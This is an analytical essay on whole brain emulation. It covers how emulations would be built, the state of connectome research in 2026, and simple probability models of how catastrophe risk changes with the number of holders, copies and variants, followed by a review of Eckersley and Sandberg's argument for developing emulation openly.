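# Proliferation of whole brain emulations and catastrophic risk

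## What a brain emulation is and what could spread

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing in software how a particular person's brain works. The usual plan is to scan the brain in very fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run it on a powerful computer. If the model is close enough to the original, it thinks and acts as that person would, with the same memories, skills and habits. Science fiction writers call this uploading. Nobody has yet done it for a human or any other animal.

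An emulation would also be a file that its holder could copy, store, edit or send abroad. A thousand copies of one good engineer could start work at the same time. People who study large-scale risk disagree about whether the world would be safer if emulations were widely held or if only a few people had them.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap for the technology, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts its central distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them by the same internal process. Suppose a brain has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input from the senses, and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own rule F simulates the brain if it gives nearly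 the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F and f are the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but its answer to a question about a childhood event that the diary leaves out will probably be made up. An emulation would either recall the event or report that the memory is missing.

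### From a brain to a running model

A wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly a connection acts or how readily a cell fires, so researchers begin by recording neurons in living brains, using electrodes or fluorescent proteins that brighten when a cell is active. They use the recordings to set the numbers in the model and, later, to check it.

Present methods scan the brain after death. Chemicals fix the tissue in place, a machine slices it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph every slice. The experts at the Oxford workshop thought an emulation would need a scan resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. This procedure destroys the brain, so the person would continue only as software, if at all.

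Software then lines up the photographs and traces each neuron through them. Its typical mistakes are breaking one neuron into several pieces and fusing two neurons into one, and human proofreaders repair these. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, estimates in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that proofreading a single mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more. The result is what Sandberg and Bostrom call a brain database, an inventory of cells and connections with an estimate of how each one behaves.

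Modellers next give every neuron an equation. A common and very simple choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, in which incoming signals raise a voltage that steadily leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse to its neighbours. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled a whole fly brain this way in 2024. They started from a table of the number of connections from each neuron to each other neuron, with a sign to show whether the connections excite or inhibit. They gave every neuron the same settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its signed count by one constant for the entire brain, which they found by trial and error. This was enough to reproduce some simple feeding behaviour. Emulating a person would require far more, above all plasticity, the rules by which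 connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear with experience, because without it an emulation could not form new memories.

Finally, the model needs something to sense and something to move, so its builders connect it to a robot or to a virtual body in a virtual world.

It is unknown how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules down to quantum physics. Most of the workshop's experts thought emulation would require a level between networks of firing neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell. Emulation assumes that details below some scale don't matter to the behaviour above it. If the brain has no such scale, emulation is infeasible.

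Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize in their roadmap that builders need to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact, but not much about how these produce intelligence. If that is right, a group that obtains a working emulation can run it without understanding how it works, and could edit it with only a vague idea of what the edit will do.

### Code, scans, copies, variants and know-how

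A *copy* is an emulation run from the same stored brain state as another. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos in the model to make copies diverge, though only within the range of what the original person might have done. Different experiences would make them diverge further. A *variant* is a copy that has diverged in these ways, been edited or retrained, or been damaged by a fault. No sharp line separates copies from variants. A *lineage* is all the copies and variants that descend from one scanned person. A *holder* is a state, company, group or person able to run emulations independently of others.

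*Open access* means that anyone may obtain the emulation code, the brain scans, or both. Which of these is available matters because either can spread without the other.

The code is the software that turns a brain database into a running mind. If it were published without a database, thousands of people might install it and still have nobody to run, much like a program that imitates an old games console but comes without any games. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that a firm would pay for the research without a good chance of owning the result, so commercial code would probably be closed at first.

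The scan of a particular person could be public while the code stays with one company. A raw scan would hardly spread at all because of its size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. But Schons puts the memory for a simple human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes, roughly a millionth of that. The finished brain database is therefore the form that would leak or that a volunteer would post. It might be unusable for years until a second team wrote code to run it, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

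Running copies can be common while both the code and the scans stay locked up. A company might rent out a million copies by the hour, taking in customers' work and sending back results, without letting any file leave its own machines. There would then be a million copies but only one holder. If ten governments had one copy each, there would be only ten copies but ten holders, and it is far from obvious which arrangement is more dangerous.

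Variants also complicate the count. The same company could make thousands of them in private, or it could keep the full version to itself and release one cut-down variant, for example one without the original person's private memories.

The know-how to make new scans is probably the slowest of these to spread, and the fruit fly is a small example. In September 2026 an international team published a wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Tracing the neurons then took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the work. The map is free to download, and TechSpot's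 *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reported that developers used it to play the video game Doom within days, but having the map did not make them any more able to map a second fly. Know-how can also spread without a scan. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a programme that aims to make the mapping technology available to more people.

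For humans, the difference in cost between making a scan and copying one could be much larger. Extrapolating from current methods, Schons estimates that the first complete human wiring map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. At such prices, there would be very few lineages, and nearly all growth in the number of emulations would come from copying the same few people.

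### What could go wrong

A catastrophic risk is a chance of serious worldwide harm, such as the death of many millions of people. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future might have held. Four such outcomes come up repeatedly in discussions of emulation.

One risk is that a government or a small group could take over by staffing its army, police and offices with copies of people it trusts. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises on high-impact careers, adds that digital people do not die or physically age, so whatever values they hold could stay in force for a very long time. In the profile's worst cases, the result is a totalitarian order that never falls.

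War is another risk. If a state is about to gain many tireless emulated engineers and strategists, its rivals have a reason to attack before then. Emulations could also design the weapons.

A third outcome could occur without anyone choosing it. If holders compete and each keeps running the variants that produce the most for the least computing time, variants that spend hours on friendship, children or play will get fewer copies, because they use more computing time per unit of work. After enough rounds of this, the population might care about very little that present-day humans value.

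Emulations could also be victims themselves. Anyone with the file and a computer could run a person in secret, in misery, as many times as the hardware allows. People still disagree about whether software can suffer. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, who judged brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience in principle. The respondents also expected the public to underestimate how much such minds can suffer or flourish. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already take the subject seriously. If the respondents are right, mistreating emulations could be a catastrophe even if no biological human were harmed.

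An emulation would at least begin with human motives, which 80,000 Hours counts in its favour. But humans can be selfish and cruel, and their motives might not persist in such a strange environment. Still, in a 2013 paper that 80,000 Hours cites, Daniel Eth and colleagues judged the most likely future to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

### The state of the science in late 2026

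The best-studied case is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its first wiring map in 1986 and have mapped about ten individuals since, but no one has yet built a faithful emulation. Recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once. A wiring map also lacks some of the information an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that activated cells with light and measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because some of them travel outside the synapses.

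Work on flies has gone further. The male fly map of September 2026 contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of an earlier fly map to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. The simulated fly cannot form a memory, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out. In September, Mineault examined the hobbyists' demonstrations and found that most of those with available source code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained heavily on one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

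The largest densely reconstructed piece of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing some 120,000 of them. The largest human piece is also a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Human-scale models exist in a loose sense. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of natural speed, but they had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project announced in November that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. That model would be a simulation by the definitions above.

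Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The stated margin of error on the human date is 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, gave much the same forecast in May 2026, calling human emulation "likely a few decades away". That forecast is hardly independent, because one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report. 80,000 Hours thinks emulation is likely this century unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events.

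Schons doubts that AI will shorten the wait dramatically, because so much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. That seems fair for fixing and imaging brains, but it is less convincing for proofreading, which was once the largest expense. A Google program called PATHFINDER has already cut the human labour of proofreading about eightyfold.

Schons also expects the first human models to be generic, with data pooled from many people, and considers transferring one individual's memories and personality a further and more speculative step. Anyone deciding whether to release a generic model would face an added difficulty, because they would have no single person whose character they could look into beforehand.

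These forecasts leave perhaps two decades, and possibly far more, to decide who gets the code, whose brains are imaged and where the files end up. Those choices will determine the number of holders, running copies and variants, and these three numbers may not rise or fall together. Would more holders, more copies and more variants raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

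## How risk could change with the number of emulations

How risk changes with the number of emulations depends on how a catastrophe would begin and whether anyone could stop it. If every holder of emulations is a separate source of accidents, each new holder adds risk. If the main danger is that one holder overpowers everybody else, a few rivals could make the world safer. Identical copies may all have the same fault, in which case the hundredth copy adds little to the chance that something goes wrong. If holders can block one another's attacks, many holders might be safer than a few.

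A short formula for each of these patterns shows how differently they behave. The numbers below are invented and only show the shapes of the curves, because nobody knows the real values for emulation. In each formula, n is the number of holders, except under shared failure, where it is the number of copies.

### Independent failure

Suppose that each holder has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, whether by accident, through a bad edit or on purpose, and that one holder's luck has no effect on another's. A single holder avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, and all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

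1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1% for one holder, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The first few holders each add almost one percentage point. Later ones add less only because a catastrophe is already likely without them.

The count should include only those who could do the damage. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the same formula to people able to end civilisation with engineered germs, and counted only those with everything needed to make and deliver a weapon. By that standard, Sotos put the number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although bomb designs are fairly well known. Likewise, people who had emulation code but lacked a brain database or a computer large enough to run an emulation would not count.

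Even if nobody is reckless, p can be substantial. Suppose several laboratories have the same person's scan. Each wants what is best for the world and will publish the scan if it estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms. If publication is in fact harmful, most of them will probably see that. But a single release makes the scan public, so the outcome depends on the laboratory that most overestimates the benefit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

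In their model, p comes from errors in the agents' estimates of an initiative's value. Let V be the true value and F(x) the chance that an agent's error is below x. An agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N, which is the formula above. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A lone agent then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

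Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that resembles the release of a scan. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Agents who know about the curse can correct for it by considering what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, and requiring a higher estimate before they act. In a version of the model where the true value also follows a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. A majority vote among five agents does almost as well as perfect knowledge. The essay *Rational unilateralists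 aren’t so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every group of agents.

Another essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that people tend to invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. History contains many admirable mavericks. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have kept quiet if he had deferred to his colleagues. They reply that such successes may be more memorable than failures, and that in the past the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority. Neither reply shows how often mavericks are right. For emulation, though, a mistaken release would be much harder to undo than a mistaken decision to wait.

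Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes an extreme case of independent failure. It holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. In his "easy nukes" example, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon even if they were sure to be caught. If ten million people had the weapon and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that nobody would use it is about 1 in 22,000. Bostrom suggests that even if persuasion and screening halved the number of would-be destroyers, the risk might fall by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how many destroyers it would take to cause a catastrophe.

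Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and emulations may not fit it. Someone who runs one stolen copy on rented hardware gains an unpaid assistant and could do far less harm than someone with a nuclear bomb, although running ten thousand copies of a skilled virologist might bring them much closer to that level of harm. Independent failure is therefore most plausible if a single small holder could do enormous harm, and if holders differ enough in their people, methods and mistakes that their failures are unrelated.

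### Domination

Now suppose that the danger is a takeover. A sole holder has a chance q of seizing lasting control, and each additional holder makes this harder. A simple way to express it is

q/n

With q at 30%, the risk is 30% for one holder, 15% for two and 3% for ten. The formula is only a convenience, since no theory of politics implies that doubling the number of holders halves the risk. A *singleton* is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. One reason to set q well below 100% is that a sole holder might never create a singleton, or might create one that governs well.

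In practice, holders would probably bring the risk of accidents and the risk of a takeover together. If the two are unrelated, the world has to escape both, and the combined risk is

1 − (1 − p)^n (1 − q/n)

With the same numbers as before, the risk is 30.7% with one holder and 16.7% with two. It is lowest, at about 10.6%, with six holders, then rises to 12.3% with ten and 63.5% with a hundred. The risk falls at first because the first few rivals remove most of the danger of a takeover, and later rises because new holders mainly add to the risk of accidents.

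The best number depends on the ratio of the two risks. When both are small, the total risk is roughly np + q/n, which is lowest when n is the square root of q/p. Here that is √30, or about 5.5. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best number would be seventeen, and the total risk would be 3.4%. The model therefore doesn't support six in particular, or even a small number. It does show that when both dangers are real, the safest arrangement can lie between a monopoly and free access for everyone.

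Domination is plausible if a lead in emulation turns into military or political power before anyone can catch up. Additional holders reduce this risk only if they are real rivals, so ten laboratories that answer to one government count as one holder.

Some measures that reduce accidents could make a takeover easier. Bostrom's general remedies for a vulnerable world are very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Both would reduce the number of people able to cause a disaster on their own, but they would also concentrate power. A policy that lowers p while raising q could leave the world worse off. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

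### Shared failure

A hundred copies of one person don't make a hundred unrelated decisions. If the original had a hidden weakness, such as a tendency to obey anyone who sounds official, every copy starts with it. Let r be the fraction of the risk that all copies have in common. This part counts once, however many copies are running, while the rest builds up as it does under independent failure:

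rp + (1 − r)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

If r is 1, a hundred copies carry the same 1% risk as one copy. If r is 0.5, they carry a risk of about 32%. Even if r is 0.9, the risk is about 7%, so a small amount of independence greatly increases the risk when there are many copies.

The formula seems to favour making many identical copies because it gives only the chance that at least one fails, not how many fail together. If each of a hundred copies has a 1% chance of failing, one fails on average, whether their failures are shared or independent. With fully independent failures, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy fails, but only about a 0.05% chance that six or more do. With fully shared failure, there is a 1% chance that all hundred fail at once, and otherwise none fails. Identical copies are therefore far safer if one rogue copy is enough for a catastrophe, but about twenty times as dangerous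 if it takes six.

Whether the failure of one copy could cause a catastrophe depends on its job. A copy with sole control of a dangerous laboratory might cause one by itself. An army or power grid run by copies could probably withstand the failure of one, because its colleagues would notice, but not the failure of all of them in the same week.

Copies that have run only briefly from the same stored state could plausibly fail together. Experience and editing make them differ, which probably lowers r. But emulations of unrelated people could also fail together if they all ran on the same code. Sotos notes that designed software would probably be less diverse than evolved organisms, which could make it comparatively easy to build something that destroys a whole population of machine minds. Copies might also choose to act together. Carl Shulman uses the term *superorganism* for a group of related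 emulations that are each willing to be deleted for the group's aims.

### Mutual defence

More holders could also mean more people able to stop an attacker. If each of n holders launches an attack with probability p, there will be np attacks on average. If each of the other n − 1 holders independently has a chance d of stopping an attack, it gets past all of them with probability (1 − d)^(n−1). The expected number of unstopped attacks is

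np(1 − d)^(n−1)

With p at 1% and d at 5%, the expected number of attacks is 1% for one holder and 6.3% for ten, peaks at about 7.5% near twenty, and falls to 0.6% at a hundred. (At such low values, these numbers are nearly the same as probabilities.) Partial spread is the worst case here because there are already many possible attackers and still too few defenders. Risk doesn't fall below its level with one holder until there are 89. If a government accepted this pattern and began to share emulations widely, but stopped at twenty holders, it would leave the risk at about its highest level.

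The risk peaks at roughly 1/d holders. If d were 20%, it would peak at only 2%, with four or five holders. If d were 1%, the risk would still be rising when the hundredth holder arrived.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found a similar hump when they asked what happens as an attacker and a defender both invest more. One of their models concerns flaws in software. A program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker puts in effort A, the defender puts in effort D, and they search independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. The attacker can therefore expect to end up with

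min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

useful flaws. In a program with ten flaws, the attacker ends up with 0.9 of them on average if each side finds one, 2.5 if each side finds five, and none if each side finds all ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker. Later there are few left for the defender to miss. An army that guards a long border benefits from numbers in a similar way, once it has enough troops to leave no gaps.

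Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, and the defender must be able to cover every point. Until the defender has covered them all, the attacker must have gaps to use. The attack must fail overall if it fails at every point, and do real harm if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship faces A missiles and fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is

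Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile and Q is the chance that a surviving missile strikes the ship. The exponent is the number of interceptors per missile. If both sides double their numbers, the exponent stays the same and the ship takes twice as many hits.

The mutual defence formula is similar to this one, but its exponent grows with n because it assumes that every other holder gets a chance to stop every attack. That is optimistic. If only ten others are ever able to act, the exponent stays at ten, and a hundred holders can expect 0.6 unstopped attacks instead of 0.006. The analogy with Garfinkel and Dafoe is also loose, since they vary how much two opponents invest, not the number of holders. Still, their conditions suggest that mutual defence might work against software attacks, because anyone who finds the flaw can publish a fix that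 protects everyone. It might fail against a pathogen designed by emulated biologists, which could spread before any other holder knew it existed. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, treat computer security as the deciding factor in whether openness is safer.

Defenders also have to make the effort. The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares tasks that depend on everyone's total effort with tasks that depend on the least careful person. Adding people makes a system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Keeping a scan secret is the second kind of task, since one careless holder is enough to expose it. Watching for attackers may be closer to the first, but each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In Varian's model with identical people, total effort stays the same however many join. If that happened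 here, and a hundred holders together put in only as much effort as twenty had, d would fall from 5% to 1%. The expected number of unstopped attacks would then be 0.37, about sixty times as many as when everyone did their share.

Defenders are also weaker if they are similar to one another. If all of them run the same security software and overlook the same attack, they have in effect one chance to stop it instead of ninety-nine, and the expected number of unstopped attacks among a hundred holders is 0.95. Similarity between attackers and defenders has the opposite effect. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, because the defender has then probably repaired whatever the attacker finds.

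Research on nuclear weapons suggests that fear of retaliation could produce the same rise and fall in risk. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assume that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has the bomb, but is unlikely to if both do. Among ten states, the number of pairs in which only one state has the bomb is nine when one state is armed, twenty-five when five are, and zero when all ten are. The risk of nuclear war therefore rises and then falls as the bomb spreads, and they conclude that unequal possession may be more dangerous than proliferation.

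Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, advise caution about such results. Whether another nuclear state makes war more or less likely depends on how much each state's chance of starting a war changes, and most models can give only the direction of that change. Brito and Intriligator also think that accidents and other unintended behaviour probably matter more than deliberate attacks. The threat of retaliation deters only deliberate attacks, so if they are right, nuclear proliferation looks more like independent failure. Emulation could be similar, since other holders may be very good at deterring an invasion but do nothing to prevent a technician's mistake.

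The table compares the patterns using the same invented values as before (p = 1%, q = 30%, r = 0.5 and d = 5%).

| Pattern | n = 1 | n = 6 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failure | 1% | 5.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| Domination | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Independent failure and domination | 30.7% | 10.6% | 19.4% | 63.5% |
| Shared failure | 1% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| Mutual defence (expected unstopped attacks) | 1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 0.6% |

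As the number of holders grows from twenty to a hundred, the risk more than triples under independent failure but falls by more than 90% under mutual defence. Two people could agree on how likely any given holder is to attack or have an accident and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about whether the other holders could prevent or limit the harm.

### What the formulas leave out

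None of the formulas includes time. If p is a chance per year, the risk recurs every year and accumulates. Sotos shows that with E holders, each with an annual chance P of causing a catastrophe, the probability of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the chance of a catastrophe reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is 1%, this takes about seventy years with one holder, seven years with ten and a little over eight months with a hundred. Growth in the number of holders shortens the time further. In one of Sotos's examples, growth of 1% a year reduces the median survival time from 600 years to about 190.

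Mutual defence also looks less reassuring over longer periods. An annual risk of 0.6% adds up to about an even chance of catastrophe within 110 years, unless the defenders keep improving.

A takeover may be a danger mainly in the first year or two, while somebody has a large lead. If the 30% risk of a takeover applies once and the 1% risk of accidents recurs for ten years, the best number of holders falls from six to two. More holders would be better if accidents happened mostly in the early years and the risk of a takeover persisted.

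Holders are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Sotos points out that, for a given average chance of disaster per holder, differences between holders raise the total risk. The increase can be small. If one of ten holders has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the others have none, the total risk is 10%, compared with 9.6% if each had a 1% chance. But if one of a hundred holders is certain to cause a catastrophe and the others are harmless, the total risk is 100%, compared with 63% if each had a 1% chance. This matters for open access, because a file that anyone can download will also reach the people who want it for the most harmful purposes.

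Having many holders protects less against domination when they are unequal in size. Suppose that one of ten holders has 90% of the computing power and the other nine share the rest equally. Economists often convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. In this case the result is about 1.2 holders, so the risk of a takeover is about 24%, compared with 3% for ten equal holders. Giving the code to thousands of hobbyists would hardly change this figure if they had almost no hardware.

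Finally, the formulas treat every catastrophe as equally bad. Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from that in a century or two, but it might never recover from a takeover. If we count a takeover as ten times as bad as an accident, and keep the values used above, the number of holders that minimises total expected harm rises from six to nineteen. The chance of some catastrophe is then almost twice as high as with six.

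## Eckersley and Sandberg's case for open emulation

Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2014, argues directly for open emulation. Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and led the team there that wrote free encryption software. Anders Sandberg had co-written the 2008 roadmap. Eckersley and Sandberg ask whether emulation has any predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. Their argument has six steps:

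1. The danger of emulation probably depends on the order in which the earlier research succeeds.
2. Earlier emulation appears safer, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.
3. It may also be safer if scanning succeeds before neuroscientists fully understand the brain, because there would then be more emulations at the start.
4. If owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, emulation is comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics.
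5. If owners can keep the computers that run emulations secure, open technology appears safer than closed technology. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous.
6. Some arguments suggest that computers can be secured. Tentatively, then, it would be good policy to develop emulation with open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

The claims about timing are largely separate from the claims about security, and someone could reject both and still favour open code. The recommendation names methods and software but not brain scans, so it is narrower than open access to everything. Open science usually includes sharing data, though, and in this field the data would include brain scans that could be run as people.

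### Sooner, on slower computers

The argument for hurrying is older than the paper. In October 2010, Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk about AI, and Sandberg summarised it in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). A singularity here means a period in which machine intelligence rapidly increases itself. If computing power is the last thing needed for human-level AI, the first such program will need about as much hardware as its makers can afford, and they will be able to run more copies only as computers improve. If the last thing needed is instead a scientific insight, and it comes decades after the hardware was good enough, many copies, or very fast ones, could run almost at once. Sandberg calls the spare computing capacity in the second case a *hardware overhang*, and notes that emulation could have one too if progress in neuroscience stalls.

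As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in 2050 the computers for one emulation cost $1 million, and that the price halves every two years. If the science was ready in 2050, a project with a billion dollars for hardware could run a thousand copies. If the science was ready only in 2070, the same budget would pay for about a million. The first project would take twenty years to reach a million, and in that time other people could pass laws, build rival projects and find out what goes wrong.

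Emulations developed later could also run faster, a point Eckersley made in an interview with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A copy running at a hundred times human speed would experience a year in under four days. If a parliament took six months to respond to an event, fifty years would have passed for the copy.

Sandberg argues in a blog post that a sudden change would be worse because most societies would be unprepared, and being first would bring such a large advantage that projects would be tempted to compromise on safety. There would also be little warning, because few people would be watching a field that had disappointed everyone for decades.

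In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate how often each situation would arise. In the model, emulation arrives once there is enough affordable computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Sandberg gave each requirement a range of possible dates, drew 100,000 random combinations, and recorded which requirement was met last. Hardware came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In the model, emulation has an even chance of arriving before 2064, if it ever arrives.

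The model also estimates how many emulations a million dollars could run when the technology first arrives, since at about that price an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. If hardware comes last, the number is at most one. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, it is usually below a thousand, but it reaches several billion in the most extreme quarter of cases. Sandberg doubts that those extreme cases deserve much weight, and says the predictions need "a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine one person's guesses. They are also sensitive to the data. When Sandberg used a different historical record of computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of cases and neuroscience in 51%.

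The model supports a weaker claim than "sooner is safer". Funding neuroscience or scanning brings emulation forward only when one of them is the obstacle, which is 43% of cases with the first set of prices and 68% with the second. An early date doesn't guarantee a small overhang either, because the overhang depends on how long the hardware has been sufficient before someone works out how to use it. Cases held up by scanning or neuroscience tend to come earlier in the model than cases held up by hardware, but some of them still have an enormous overhang because emulating a brain turns out to need much less computing power than expected.

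That wait may already be approaching. The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons ran at 1/120th of natural speed in 2024. If computing prices halve every two years, a machine costing the same could run such a model in real time by about 2038, roughly a decade before Schons expects a human emulation. Hardware will therefore probably not be the last technology to arrive if very simple neurons are enough, though it still might be if an emulation also has to track the chemistry inside each cell.

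If emulation arrives early, when a single emulation needs the largest computer in the world, only the owners of such computers can run it, and publishing the code gives them no new rivals. With hardware prices halving every two years, an organisation with a tenth of the leader's budget could run its first copy almost seven years after the leader. Slow hardware makes the change gradual, but it also leaves whoever starts first with few or no rivals for several years, when the danger of domination is greatest.

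Other critics worry about AI risk. 80,000 Hours points out that people might still build more capable kinds of AI after emulation, in which case humanity would face two dangerous transitions and perhaps a higher total risk. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that unfinished emulation research could reveal how the brain learns and help people build dangerous AI. It makes an exception if another group has already worked out the brain's learning algorithms, since an emulation project could then add little dangerous information and might be worth racing to finish.

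Sandberg has argued the other side. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarised a workshop where he discussed this with Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research. According to Carboncopies, they concluded that emulation would not necessarily reveal much of use to AI, because it need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. That fits the roadmap's hypothesis that builders can copy the brain's parts without knowing how the whole works. The conclusion applies less well to a project that cannot solve the neuroscience, because the insight it lacks would be the kind that AI researchers might use.

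### Scans before understanding

An emulation needs both a scan and the rules by which neurons compute. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats these as largely independent problems, so either could be solved first.

If scanning succeeds first, and archives hold scans of a thousand people when someone works out how to run them, there could soon be a thousand lineages. If scanning succeeds last, the first person scanned becomes the first emulation, and every emulation is a copy of that person until a second scan is ready. Sandberg's 2014 paper describes the same possibility, with a few brains serving as templates for many emulations.

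A large first population could be safer because copies of one person would not be the only emulations at the start, and a hidden weakness in one person would not affect every emulation. If the thousand scans were in twenty countries, there might also be twenty holders of emulations within a year.

But a thousand people are harder to vet than one. In the 2015 interview, Eckersley's first example of a risk was a person with dangerous personality traits, such as a sociopath, gaining power through emulation. If one person in a hundred has such traits, a thousand people chosen at random would almost certainly include several. A project with one volunteer could spend years on psychological tests, although everything would depend on the result. More lineages therefore reduce the risks of domination and shared failure, but raise the risk that at least one lineage fails independently.

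The cost of scanning is another obstacle. Schons estimates that each human wiring map after the first would cost tens of billions of dollars, and at that price nobody would build an archive of a thousand. The first population would be large only if scanning became far cheaper before the neuroscience was finished. Old scans might also turn out to be worthless. Until researchers know which details of a neuron matter, they can't be sure the scanner is recording them, and they can't rescan a brain because scanning destroys it.

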